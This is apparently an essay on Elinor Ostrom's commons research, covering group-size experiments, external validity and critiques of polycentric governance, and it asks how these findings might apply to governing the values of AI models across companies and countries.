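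Xu and colleagues tested sanctions in groups of two sizes, with 560 students at Zhejiang University in China. In each round, a student received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among the group. Every student played ten rounds with the option to punish low contributors and ten without it. Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target.

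In groups of four, each token given paid 0.4 tokens back to every member, for a total of 1.6. One set of 40-person groups had the same return of 0.4 per member, so each token created 16 tokens for the group. In the other set, the total was again 1.6, so each member got back only 0.04.

Punishment worked about as well with 40 people as with four when the return per member was the same. When the return was only 0.04, punishment still raised contributions over the ten rounds, but by the last round its effect was significantly smaller than in either of the other two treatments, and there was only weak evidence that it still had any effect.

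The main difficulty seems to be coordination. Suppose a quarter of the members contribute little. In a group of four, three people may each punish the one offender, who learns that the others object. In a group of 40, thirty people face ten offenders and nobody knows whom the others are punishing, so some offenders are punished more than enough and others not at all. The 40-person groups with the higher return overcame this by spending more per person on punishment. Those with the lower return did not, and a smaller proportion of their low contributors received any punishment.

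A court or an elected official could solve the coordination problem by deciding whom to punish, as the syndics at Valencia did for thousands of farmers. So a large group probably needs some division of labour to punish well, but not necessarily an outside authority.

### Olson's argument about large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups will usually fail to provide things that would benefit all their members, unless something besides this shared interest makes the members contribute. He attributed this failure to free riding, which economists had already noticed with public goods, as Dietz and colleagues note.

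In the worked example, a member of a group of N people who pays 1 gets 3/N back, which is 0.60 in a group of five and 0.003 in a group of 1,000. In the small group he loses only 0.40 by contributing, so a little goodwill might be enough to make him do it. In the large group he loses almost all of what he pays.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested the argument directly in 87 experiments with 1,908 students, using groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student divided tokens between a private account and a group account over ten rounds. Since 100 people would not fit in the laboratory, most sessions ran over days or weeks, with students logging in separately. The reward was usually up to three extra points on a course grade. A student who missed a round after the first counted as putting nothing in the group account.

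The groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than the groups of 4 and 10. Xu and colleagues note that this held when each member got back 0.3 for every 1 that anyone gave. When each got back 0.75, size made no significant difference. If numbers alone caused free riding, as Olson claimed, the groups of 100 should have done worst.

The result is surprising but narrow, because Isaac and colleagues kept the return to each member constant across the group sizes they compared. At a return of 0.3 per member, contributing 1 unit creates a total of 1.2 units in a group of four and 30 in a group of 100. The larger groups therefore had far more to gain by cooperating, which probably influenced the students at least somewhat. Only three of the experiments used 100 people at that return. Isaac and Walker had earlier found, in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988),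 that larger groups did worse when the return to each member fell as the group grew.

Olson's conclusion therefore depends on what the group is trying to provide. In a fishery, the benefit of a given amount of restraint is divided among more people as the fleet grows, so each gets less. With a public good such as a radio broadcast, each person's benefit need not shrink as the group grows. If a developer's rules make a model more honest, a user gains about as much whether there are a thousand other users or a hundred million. In this respect AI values look more like the public goods in the experiments where large groups did well. But a student in those experiments could see that his tokens raised everyone's earnings. It is much less clear what a single user could contribute to a model's values, or whether that contribution would make a noticeable difference.

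### Evidence from forests

Field studies have mostly found that success neither rises nor falls steadily with group size. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) studied village forest councils in the Kumaon region of the Indian Himalaya and found that medium-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to arrange for guards. This may be because very small villages can't afford a guard and large ones struggle to make everybody pay.

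Yang and colleagues (2013, *PNAS*) found a similar pattern in the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, where groups of households shared responsibility for monitoring parcels of forest. Groups of intermediate size put in the most effort, and their forest cover increased the most. They controlled for other differences between the groups and measured the forest as well as people's behaviour, so their evidence is stronger than a count of which villages had guards. Even a "large" group at Wolong included only the households responsible for a single parcel, so the weaker results of large groups do not show that a town or a country would fail.

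Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom (2004) reviewed research from a network of forest studies and suggested why findings on group size conflict. Researchers define a group in different ways, the effect of size is not linear, and rules can offset the disadvantages of size. They also pointed out that size may be a result of success. A well-run forest association may attract and keep members, while a badly run one shrinks or breaks up. If so, a survey could find large groups doing well even though size had made their work harder.

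It is fairly well settled that self-governance does not stop working at any single group size. But nobody knows what size is best for a given task, or how much of the decline beyond that size good monitoring and rules could prevent. The largest groups in these experiments had 100 members, and the field cases reach only a few thousand. Users of an AI model, who may number in the hundreds of millions, could not rely on knowing each other or on everyone having a turn to speak. The handful of companies that train the most capable models could in principle rely on both, if they expect to keep dealing with each other and can see when one of them breaks a promise.

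## What would have to hold for local findings to apply globally?

Nearly every group that Ostrom studied lived in one area and shared one resource. Whether their experience applies to a worldwide problem is a question of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which it was made. Listing similarities and differences, as people often do, does little to answer it. Such a list might note that users can ruin both a fishery and the atmosphere, but that the atmosphere has eight billion users. Most differences between two places have no effect on the outcome, however, and one that nobody thought to list can prevent the finding from holding.

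### When a finding transfers

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie offer a better test in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They separate the claim that a policy worked somewhere from the claim that it will work here. Getting from the first claim to the second requires showing that the same cause can operate in the new setting and that its support factors, the conditions it needs to produce its effect, are present there. For example, striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen.

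One of their main examples is about child nutrition. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave young children extra food and taught their mothers about nutrition, and evaluators judged it a success. A project in Bangladesh followed the same model and achieved little. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and a mother-in-law shared out the food, so the mothers had little control over what their children ate. Some families also served the extra food in place of a normal meal. Both projects worked with poor families in South Asia, but that similarity was not enough for the model to work in both places.

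A lot depends on how one describes the cause. "Teach the mother" did not carry over to Bangladesh, but "teach whoever controls the food" might have. Similarly, if the fishers of Alanya succeeded because they drew lots for sites every September, their success has no bearing on air pollution. If they succeeded because someone with a reason to object was on the spot whenever a violation occurred, it could bear on many things that look nothing like fishing. It would still need support factors, such as violations that people can see and other users who back the person wronged. (The description can also become too general. "Good enforcement improves compliance" is true everywhere and tells nobody what to do.)

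Someone who wants to apply Ostrom's findings globally has to show that the support factors are present at that scale. A critic who objects has to name a support factor that villages have and the world lacks, not just point out that the world is bigger than a village.

### Reasons to expect transfer

In the 1990s, McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that many local and global problems are alike in substance. They also thought the underlying logic of the situation is "fundamentally similar" at both scales, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar too. They warned that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

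Likeness of substance misled people in Bangladesh. The point about logic is stronger. If ten countries replace the ten herdsmen, and extra pollution replaces the extra animals, the arithmetic can be exactly the same. Each country would also be more willing to hold back if it were sure the others would. That is a good reason to think the same cause could operate among countries. But the arithmetic describes only the problem, not whether the countries can see each other's pollution or punish a cheat.

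The warning about undermining local cooperation is sound. An international agreement to protect forests depends on the people who live beside them, as the overcutting in Nepal suggests, so anyone who writes global rules has a reason to study villages. But that reason would hold even if no village method worked between states, so the warning isn't really an argument for transfer.

In *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox argued more broadly that the eight design principles follow from how cooperation evolves, and so hold for nearly any group that must work together towards a shared goal. Selfish individuals tend to do better than cooperative ones within a group, but groups of cooperators tend to do better than groups of selfish individuals. Cooperation can therefore spread if something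 limits what individuals can gain at their own group's expense. Monitoring, graduated sanctions and fair shares all do this. On this view, a school or a company needs the same protections as a fishery.

Wilson and two colleagues had already tested some of these ideas at a school in Binghamton, New York. They randomly assigned struggling 9th and 10th graders to a programme they had designed. Those in the programme did better than the comparison group, and about as well as the city's average student on state exams. The result is impressive, but the programme changed many things at once, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. *Design Principles of Common Property Institutions* (Grashuis and Dary, 2021) applies the general version of the principles to farmer cooperatives in Ghana. This work extends the principles to new activities but hardly to a larger scale. School staff know who their students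 are and can see who is misbehaving, and taxpayers pay for the staff.

The evolutionary argument also relies on competition between groups. A badly run cooperative may lose its members to a better one, so good rules can spread. Humanity has no rival, so nothing selects for good global governance. Companies compete, but a company can win by pleasing its customers while harming everyone else.

### Does the argument extend to AI?

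Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the same evolutionary reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals and make decisions with some independence. He asks how a firm can keep these agents and its human staff working for its purposes. He treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", rules that change the payoffs of an interaction so that cooperation becomes worthwhile.

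His worked example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. Each player serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves three. Defecting shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both defect and each serves a year more than if both had cooperated.

Harré then adds a graduated sanction. A player who defects serves an extra λk years, where k is the number of times he has defected before and λ is the severity of the penalty. Defection saves exactly one year, so it no longer benefits the player once λk is greater than 1. If λ is 0.4, the first defection adds no extra time, the second adds 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. A player who considers only the current round would defect three times and then stop. One who looks ahead might stop earlier, since each defection increases the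 penalty for later ones.

This is correct, but the penalty works only because, in the model, somebody detects every defection, knows who committed it and can punish it. Those are the support factors, and the hard question is whether they exist. Harré describes the sanction as a top-down rule that a firm's regulatory mechanism would impose, which makes it more like an employer disciplining staff than like irrigators fining each other. The example also doesn't show why penalties should start small, since a flat penalty of 1.5 years would deter even the first defection. Harré mentions the usual reason for leniency, that people make honest mistakes, but nobody in the example makes any.

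In the rest of the model, firms' rules compete. A set of rules spreads if the people and AI agents under it perform well after subtracting the cost of monitoring, enforcement, coordination and adaptation. Elaborate oversight can therefore lose out to a simple rule such as tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

In one of three cases he discusses, Harré compares graduated sanctions with the circuit breakers and position limits used in high-speed trading, which automatically restrain a trading program at a set level of risk. The comparison is loose, because a limit on risk need not punish anyone or take account of past offences. In another case, according to Harré, a scheduling algorithm at Amazon gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which complied with company policy. Absenteeism rose, there were safety incidents and protests,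 and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré partly blames the workers' lack of say in the design. He may be right, but exhausted workers might also have protested against a schedule that their own representatives had approved.

The third case, ICANN, is the most relevant because it is worldwide. ICANN has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998, with participation from governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts. When the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, the participants created stronger ways to hold the organisation to account. This shows that many parties from many countries can run something together. However, they all need a single consistent directory, since the internet would work badly if the same address led to different places for different people. That gives them a powerful reason to stay and compromise. Two countries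 whose AI models express different values can each keep using their own, so they have less reason to compromise.

Harré's extension is an analogy that he develops mathematically and illustrates with cases. He does not test it by comparing AI arrangements that follow the principles with arrangements that do not. It also concerns the conduct of programs inside firms more than who should choose the values of a model that people use everywhere.

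### Limits that Ostrom and her colleagues set

Ostrom and colleagues wrote in 1999 that some lessons from small systems apply directly to global ones, but that the size and complexity of global commons raise new problems. They began with the conditions that favour local self-governance. Users organise when they expect the benefits to exceed the effort and expense of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing rules. The resource must be scarce enough to be worth protecting but not already ruined, and users need reliable signs of its condition. It helps if they depend on the resource for much of their income, agree on how it works, have some trust in each other, and have organised something before.

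The same article lists six challenges that global commons add. The most obvious is that having more participants, six billion people at the time, makes it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. Cultural diversity increases the stock of ideas about how to manage resources, but it also makes shared interests and understandings harder to find, especially when rich and poor countries are in conflict over money. Global resources are also more entangled. The links between biodiversity and climate are harder to follow than those between a forest and a pasture, and people in specialised jobs far from the damage struggle to see how their actions contribute to it.

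Accelerating change is a further challenge. People who learn by doing need the future to resemble the past, and it does so less as technology, populations and economies change faster. Users may cross an environmental threshold before they know it exists.

Global rules also depend on consent. Countries make them mostly by treaty, and a treaty binds only those that accept it, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Suppose a treaty needs every country to join, and each is 99% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all of them join is about 90% with ten countries, but only about 15% with 190. A village that decides by majority avoids this problem, as does a state that can compel its citizens.

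Finally, there is only one planet to experiment with. Ostrom and colleagues argue that when many groups manage similar resources separately, trial and error makes a disaster for all of them much less likely, though it doesn't make any one group less likely to fail. Suppose ten fisheries each try their own rules and each has a 20% chance of collapse. If the failures are independent, all ten will collapse about once in ten million tries. If all ten adopt the same rules, and those rules have a 20% chance of failing everywhere, the chance that all ten collapse is 20%. The expected number of collapses is two either way. This is one of the better arguments for many centres of authority, but it requires separate resources. Ten governments that share one atmosphere can try different policies, but the damage from each failure spreads to all of them.

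Ostrom and colleagues admitted that these challenges "clearly erode the confidence" with which people can build on local successes, but they still regarded the successes as starting points. They wrote that global cooperation would need communication and trust that were "beyond precedent, but not beyond possibility", and that data that nearly everyone accepted could help to create that trust.

In 2003, Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern published a shorter list of conditions in *Science*. They wrote that a commons is easier to govern when people can monitor the resource and its use cheaply, and when the resource, its users, technology and the economy change at a moderate pace. It is also easier when users often talk face to face and belong to dense social networks, can keep outsiders out at low cost, and support monitoring and enforcement themselves. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern thought that few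 places meet all these conditions and that such places are becoming rarer. They also observed that local institutions that have lasted for centuries often fail when change is rapid.

Their advice for less favourable settings was to bring together users, officials and scientists, to combine different types of institution in overlapping layers, and to design rules that people can revise as they learn. Local cases give this advice some support, but most come from places where the favourable conditions were at least partly present. So they can't show that layers of institutions will make up for missing conditions, and outside critics doubt it.

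### Stern's comparison of local and global commons

In the 1970s Stern built a laboratory game about oil depletion, in which players chose between driving to work alone and joining a carpool. He doubted that the results would hold in the wider world, because members of a small group could easily talk face to face and the citizens of a country could not. Some studies of American energy-saving programmes supported his doubts. In those studies, programmes run by community groups or city-owned utilities were more successful than similar ones run by larger, more distant organisations.

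In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asks how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies. He starts with six features that the local commons in her research tended to share and that global commons lack.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Local or regional | The whole world |
| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
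| Awareness of the damage | People use the resource on purpose, often for a living | Damage is a by-product that most users barely notice |
| Interests | Benefits and costs fall mainly on the users | Many costs fall on other places and generations |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied |
| Learning from experience | Feasible | Limited |

Fishers can hardly forget that fish are finite, because they set out to catch them, whereas drivers affect the climate while only trying to get to work. Learning from mistakes is limited because carbon dioxide goes on affecting the climate for at least a thousand years after someone emits it, and there is no second planet to compare with. The climate is also moving into a state without precedent in several thousand years, so past experience may mislead.

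The difference in interests is probably the most damaging to the case for self-governance, because good self-governance by the users can make matters worse for everybody else. In the example of the ten herdsmen, each extra animal did 2 in damage, all of it to the herdsmen. Suppose instead that only 0.5 falls on them and 1.5 falls on farmers downstream. If every herdsman adds an animal, each gains 1 and loses 0.5. The herdsmen could vote unanimously to add ten animals, monitor one another perfectly, and leave the farmers 15 worse off.

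Stern thinks much of the global problem has this form. The largest users of fossil fuels are often companies that can avoid local damage by moving elsewhere, and parts of the American coal and oil industries helped generate opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. Households also contribute but have much less at stake in any particular rule.

A resource can have users around the world without having all six of Stern's global features. The P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* quotes a 2021 paper in which David Rozas and colleagues apply Stern's comparison to Wikipedia and large open-source software projects such as Firefox. They drop the difficulty about damage, because use does not deplete an encyclopedia or a program, and the one about learning, because these communities have found ways to learn and to pass on what they know. They keep the conflicts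 of interest, the cultural differences, and part of the problem of numbers. So worldwide reach does not by itself prevent learning, which seems to depend more on whether people can undo their mistakes.

### Which principles survive?

Stern considers whether each of Ostrom's eight principles applies to global resources and technological risks. He rejects only the principle of clear boundaries, because nobody is outside the atmosphere, although national borders still matter for enforcement. He says rules that suit local conditions would "possibly" apply, since the planet has too many local conditions for anyone to specify. But rules can suit the nature of the problem. Because carbon dioxide lasts so long, a country might adopt a budget for its total emissions over 40 years instead of a target for a single future year. A country with only a target could pollute heavily until just before the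 deadline.

Stern thinks the other six apply, but he substantially changes several of them. Ostrom wanted most users to take part in making rules, whereas Stern wants "meaningful participation of the range of interested and affected parties". That would include the farmers downstream as well as the herdsmen. It also creates new difficulties, because the people who benefit and the people who suffer will disagree, and few in either group can follow the science.

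Monitors have to be independent of the largest users, because a company that reports its own pollution has a reason to understate it. Monitoring must also be worldwide, or users will move harmful activities to places where nobody checks. People also have to agree on what to measure. Assigning responsibility for pollution to whoever burns the fuel distributes it very differently from assigning it to whoever buys the resulting goods.

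Stern thinks graduated sanctions and cheap ways to settle disputes still matter, but the parties may live under different legal systems or even in different centuries. He sees some hope in reputation. Research by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski suggests that companies will voluntarily follow costly environmental standards to protect their standing with customers and competitors. An organisation that publicises good and bad conduct can therefore influence a multinational company without authority over it.

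The last two principles, that outside governments should let users make their own rules and that local bodies should sit inside larger ones, change the most. Stern warns that local freedom can be counterproductive when local users can push costs onto others, so larger bodies may have to restrict it in some respects. Larger bodies also need to provide information and money. Households that want to save energy, for example, often misjudge what would save the most or can't afford the equipment.

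Stern adds four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use a variety of institutions. Villagers can usually tell that their fish are getting scarcer, but nobody can detect ocean acidification without research, and the people who use the ocean may be unwilling to pay for that research. They are also tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were right while the science is uncertain. Deliberation is meant to make scientists answerable to the people affected, who may otherwise suspect that someone with a stake in the results paid for the research.

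When Stern answers "yes" for a principle, he means that it is still worth following, not that anyone has followed it globally or that it worked. He acknowledges that global commons, unlike local ones, don't offer many successes from which to derive principles. His own additions come largely from reasoning about the nature of global problems. Researchers have tried to test the original principles on large systems, but they have few cases to study. *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (2014) compares five: Indonesia's forests, the Great Barrier Reef, the Rhine, the ozone layer and Atlantic bluefin tuna. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight principles, and only the ozone layer is shared by the whole world.

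### Common-pool hazards

Stern also applies his revised list to emerging technologies. In *Governing the Commons for two decades*, the editorial for the journal issue containing Stern's article, Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) explain that he treats many of these technologies' risks as "common-pool hazards". These arise when some people's use of a technology puts non-users at risk of harm. People then share a danger, which the users may have little reason of their own to reduce.

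Stern's final list has seven principles: his four additions, independent monitoring, meaningful participation, and help from higher-level bodies for lower-level ones. Sanctions are no longer a separate principle and appear only among the tasks that different institutions should share. This is a significant loss because, without some threat of a penalty, users are unlikely to control a hazard that falls on outsiders. Berge and van Laerhoven also report Stern's observation that a major 2008 book on risk governance cited nothing by Ostrom in its 60-page reference list. Specialists in technological risk had apparently not drawn much on the commons research, let alone tested it.

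Stern concludes that Ostrom's principles have "considerable external validity" but need modification. He recommends self-governing institutions in addition to treaties, national regulation and market incentives, which is modest and reasonable. But "considerable" is generous, given that he drops one principle, doubts another, rewrites several and adds four. If an arrangement based on his revised list succeeded, it would do little to confirm Ostrom's original list.

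### Conditions to test for AI

Local findings can guide AI value-setting to the extent that these conditions hold:

1. There is an identifiable group whose members make the important choices, and it can exclude newcomers or bring them under its rules.
2. Members expect to keep dealing with each other, and each would lose something substantial if cooperation ended.
3. Someone independent of the members can detect violations at reasonable cost, and members agree on what counts as one.
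4. The harm from bad choices falls mainly on the members, or the outsiders who suffer it have real influence over the rules.
5. Someone can impose a penalty that a violator cannot escape by moving or by withholding consent.
6. People in different places know things that a central authority does not, and they can act on that knowledge without pushing costs onto others.
7. Change is slow enough, and mistakes are reversible enough, for people to learn from experience.

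## Why do critics say polycentric governance fails at global scale?

Critics of global polycentric governance doubt that many separate authorities can together govern something as large as the atmosphere well, though they often accept that villagers can run a fishery. The same doubt applies to any plan to divide authority over AI models' values among companies, countries and users.

Ostrom did not claim that many centres always do better than one. The Marxist geographer David Harvey (2012), in *Rebel Cities*, quotes her conclusion that large units were "part of effective governance of metropolitan regions" and that small and medium-sized ones were necessary too. One failure by a polycentric system therefore doesn't refute her theory. A critic would have to show that many centres fail at global scale under all conditions, or that they need a condition that cannot be met globally. If the missing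 condition can be met, the objection is still useful because people can learn from it what to build before they copy a local success.

### States and companies are not villagers

In *The Problem of Scale in Human/Environment Relationships* (1994), the political scientist Oran Young asked which conclusions about local commons also hold for agreements between countries. He thought that transparency matters a great deal at both levels, but that culture matters mainly in local commons and domestic implementation mainly in international agreements. Domestic implementation is the work of getting a country's own people and companies to comply. A fisher can keep a promise to leave a site alone by himself, but a government that promises to cut pollution has to get factories, farmers and drivers to pollute less.

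A government can sign an agreement to cut pollution in good faith and still break it, because domestic implementation can go wrong at several points. If parliament has a 90% chance of passing the necessary law, the ministry has an 80% chance of then enforcing it, and companies have a 70% chance of then obeying, the country has only about a 50% chance of keeping its promise. Other governments may see only that pollution has not fallen. They can't easily tell whether the country cheated and deserves a penalty, or has a weak ministry that might need help.

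The person who decides may also have less at stake than the people he represents. In the earlier example, a member who broke the rule risked losing future cooperation worth 18. Suppose the members are now ten countries, and a minister cares about future cooperation only while he is in office. If he has an 80% chance of keeping his post each year, that cooperation is worth only about 5 to him, although it is still worth 18 to his country. The chance of detection needed to deter him from breaking the rule rises from about 4% to about 14%.

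McGinnis and Ostrom argue in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that local and global problems share a logic, but this doesn't really answer Young, because it leaves open whether the parties can keep a promise. Ostrom's 1990 book contains a better answer. One of its Californian groundwater cases began in 1937, when the city of Pasadena sued Alhambra and the other main users of a shared basin, including water companies. Like a country, a city contains separate groups, including its voters, its council and the staff of its waterworks. The users of the basin nevertheless agreed to limit their pumping and largely kept to the agreement.

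Organisations even have some advantages over villagers. They keep records, can outlive their members, and can sign contracts that bind the next person in charge. There are also fewer than 200 countries, and many irrigation groups have at least that many members.

Young's objection therefore adds the condition that an agreement between organisations must include some way to check what their citizens or staff actually do, and to distinguish bad faith from incapacity. Companies that train AI models have a shorter chain of command than governments, but the last step is unusual because training may not produce the intended behaviour, even if the executives and engineers all want to keep a promise about a model's values. OpenAI admits this about its own rules. Other companies would therefore have to test the model as well as read the document.

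### Large problems need a higher authority

Harvey thinks Ostrom's admirers avoid the question of scale. He notes that most of the examples in her 1990 book involved as few as a hundred or so users, and the largest involved 15,000. In larger groups, people cannot all negotiate with each other, so she turned to nested institutions. Harvey argues that nesting is a form of hierarchy, and that much of the political left, his own side, dislikes that word so much that it never works out how large problems could be solved.

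Harvey also argues that good local solutions do not necessarily add up to a good solution for everybody. Suppose five villages along a river each decide, after a careful and fair discussion, to take a quarter of its water. The first four leave none for the fifth, so somebody has to be able to tell them to take less. They might do so voluntarily, but Harvey sees little historical evidence that communities give up advantages for strangers more than occasionally. He calls it naive to expect decentralisation to work "without strong hierarchical constraints and active enforcement".

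Harvey's main example of failure is the eurozone, the group of European countries that share a currency. The members agreed to limit their budget deficits, but most of them broke the limits, and Harvey says there was no way to make them comply. But the rules did provide for fines. The members' finance ministers had to vote for them, and in 2003 the ministers suspended the proceedings against France and Germany. So the eurozone had a higher authority on paper, but the governments it was supposed to discipline controlled it. This supports Harvey's demand for real enforcement, but it also suggests that creating a higher authority is not enough, because powerful members may capture it.

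The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, makes a similar argument with more sympathy for Ostrom. The tasks she assigns to the state include providing an arena where people can negotiate enforceable agreements at little expense, and helping to monitor compliance and punish violators. She finds every task on her list in Ostrom's own book. The Californian cases support her. The users around Los Angeles negotiated under pressure from a lawsuit, a state agency studied the basin so that everyone worked from the same figures, and the court made their settlement binding.

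No state exists at the international level to do this. Mansbridge concludes that problems such as global warming require new overarching institutions, which should perform the state's tasks while preserving local knowledge and participants' commitment.

Ostrom's defenders can accept nearly all of this. Her principles include nested institutions and governments that recognise local rules. Vincent Ostrom described a polycentric order as one in which the parts adjust to each other within a general system of rules, and McGinnis includes an overarching system of law in his definition. Hierarchy also comes in degrees. In California, the water users negotiated each city's share themselves, and the court's job was to make sure that nobody could ignore the shares. The court had far less control than a ministry that ran every well would have had.

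Harvey concedes that Ostrom "does not rule out" higher-level rules, but objects that she does not explain who would make them or how people could control them democratically. This objection is fair at the global level, because countries would have to overcome free riding to create the body that was supposed to overcome it. Villagers face the same difficulty when they hire a guard, but many live under a state that will enforce the guard's contract.

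This objection defeats the idea that many centres can manage a large shared problem without any higher authority. It does not defeat Ostrom's theory, which assumes some such authority, but it comes closest to doing so at global scale, where that authority is mostly missing. The same gap would affect AI. Two developers in California could sign a contract about their models and take each other to court, but if one of them were in Beijing, there would be no court that both governments had to obey.

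### Many centres can hide unequal power

A polycentric system can have dozens of independent authorities and still serve mainly the rich. Harvey traces the case for polycentric cities back to Charles Tiebout, Vincent Ostrom's co-author in 1961. Tiebout had proposed that a metropolis contain many small jurisdictions, each with its own taxes and services, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Harvey finds this attractive at first sight but objects that moving is easier for people with money, because good schools push up house prices.

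Suppose two towns each have 1,000 pupils and pay for their schools with a 1% tax on property. The property in one town is worth $1 billion and in the other $200 million. The first can spend $10,000 on each pupil and the second only $2,000. The poorer town would have to tax itself at 5% to match the richer one, which might drive out the residents who could afford to leave. If the towns shared their revenue at the original tax rate, each pupil would get $6,000. The inequality comes from where the boundary lies, and it can arise even if both towns are democratic.

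New York State courts found unequal schooling of this kind unconstitutional and ordered the state to move towards equal provision. Harvey takes this as evidence that equality depends on a higher authority, but he also reports that the state had failed to comply and was using a budget crisis as an excuse for delay. The case shows that a higher court can identify an injustice that neither town has a reason to fix, but it is weaker evidence that a central government will fix it.

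Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) extend the criticism beyond money in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*. They write that many polycentric systems are struggling to cope with the growing pace and scope of environmental change, and that research on these systems has handled the subject of power poorly. Morrison and her co-authors (2017) had distinguished design, pragmatic and framing power, which correspond roughly to writing the rules, carrying them out, and defining the problem the rules are supposed to solve. They wanted researchers to ask how people use each kind and in whose interests.

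For example, suppose the farmers on a canal vote to fine anyone who wastes water. Those who wrote the rule used design power. The guard who decides whether a muddy field counts as waste has pragmatic power. Somebody also used framing power to persuade the farmers that the problem was waste, not the amount of land a few families own near the head of the canal. That persuasion may have mattered more than the vote, but a researcher who only counted eligible voters would have missed it.

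When thousands of businesses adjust one AI company's model, the company still sets the limits within which they choose, even though a diagram would show what looks like a system with thousands of centres. The company also has framing power, since it decides whether a disputed matter is a safety question with a fixed answer or a preference that others may change. Adding more businesses would not reduce either power.

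The Ostrom school acknowledges the problem. McGinnis puts "structural inequities" first in his list of ways polycentric systems fail. He also warns that governance can amount to mere domination if powerful people make rules for others and exempt themselves. He answers that any group with a common problem should have several ways to address it, and so should any group harmed by others' solutions. A truly polycentric system, he writes, would let oppressed people escape such rules and govern themselves. This is a reasonable standard to aim for, but it is weaker as a defence, for the same reason that his definition is hard to use as evidence.

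A stronger defence is that power is also unequal in centralised systems. Someone still writes a single authority's rules and defines its problems, and people who lose there may have nowhere else to go. The fact that many polycentric systems are struggling does not show that centralised ones would have handled the same problems better. Morrison herself describes measuring how unequal power affects outcomes over time as a significant challenge for future research. Until somebody does that for both kinds of system, the objection gives no reason to prefer a single centre. It does mean that anyone who proposes a polycentric arrangement must say what each participant could refuse or change, not just how many participants there are.

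### Gaps, duplication and the most lenient forum

With many authorities, each may think that a task belongs to another. McGinnis acknowledges that citizens of a polycentric system may struggle to tell which official to blame for a bad result, which makes bad officials harder to remove. Organising people across several bodies also takes a lot of time and money. His list of failures also includes inequality, a bias towards small changes, high complexity, structural fissures, coordination failures, and a lack of normative clarity. People who want AI models to reflect many moral traditions might see the last as partly a merit. He expects that greater public satisfaction will often make up for the extra trouble, but it will not do so everywhere.

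Duplicating oversight can reduce errors or increase them. Suppose one inspector misses 20% of dangerous faults. If a second inspector is equally careful and works independently, both will miss the same fault only 4% of the time. But if each feels less responsible because the other is also checking, and so misses 50%, the two of them, still working independently, will together miss 25%, which is more than one careful inspector would miss alone.

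The same governance structure can produce very different results, as American drinking water shows. *Breaking bad* compares New York City, whose water system has been an international model of collaborative governance for decades, with Flint, Michigan, which became notorious for neglect in the mid-2010s. City, state and federal authorities shared responsibility in both places. In 2014 Flint began drawing water from a local river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into people's homes. State and federal regulators were slow to act.

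Flint, however, was then under a state-appointed manager who could overrule its elected council. Residents complained about the water early on, but their elected officials could do little about it. The harm could be blamed equally well on having many centres or on the state's disabling one of them. It would be hard to decide between these explanations from two cities.

Critics also worry about forum shopping, in which a company or government goes to whichever authority will treat it most favourably. Suppose a company needs approval from only one of ten regulators, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lax. The chance that at least one is lax is about 65%, and adding regulators raises it. But if the company needs approval from all ten, it has to satisfy the strictest of them, and adding regulators makes it more likely that a harmless product is blocked. So whether many centres produce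 weak rules or strict ones depends on how their decisions combine.

An AI developer that can serve the whole world from one country needs only one lenient government to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. If other countries can block the service, the developer must satisfy each of them or offer different versions. Blocking is much less effective against an open-weight model, because people can copy it and run it themselves.

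McGinnis returned to such failures with Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), which looks for causes of dysfunction within the systems. Forum shopping could make a system deteriorate without any outside shock. If a lenient regulator attracts more companies, it may earn more fees and have more reason to stay lenient. Stricter regulators then lose business and may relax their own rules. Mutual adjustment, which is supposed to make polycentric systems work, would make them worse in this case.

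### Should AI governance have one centre?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) compares a central international organisation for AI with a fragmented set of institutions, drawing on the history of other international regimes.

Critics argue that a single central organisation can have more influence over states than several overlapping ones, and that its members avoid the expense of funding and attending them all. However, a central body may be slow and brittle. Strict rules also discourage countries from joining, so a treaty that every country signs may demand too little to achieve much.

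Forum shopping and coordination did not clearly favour either centralised or polycentric governance. A well-designed central body might stop countries from seeking out the weakest rules and keep policies consistent. But forum shopping can also be beneficial, for instance when it lets supporters of a good proposal take it to another organisation after a powerful state blocks it in the first. Separate institutions may also learn to coordinate without anyone in charge.

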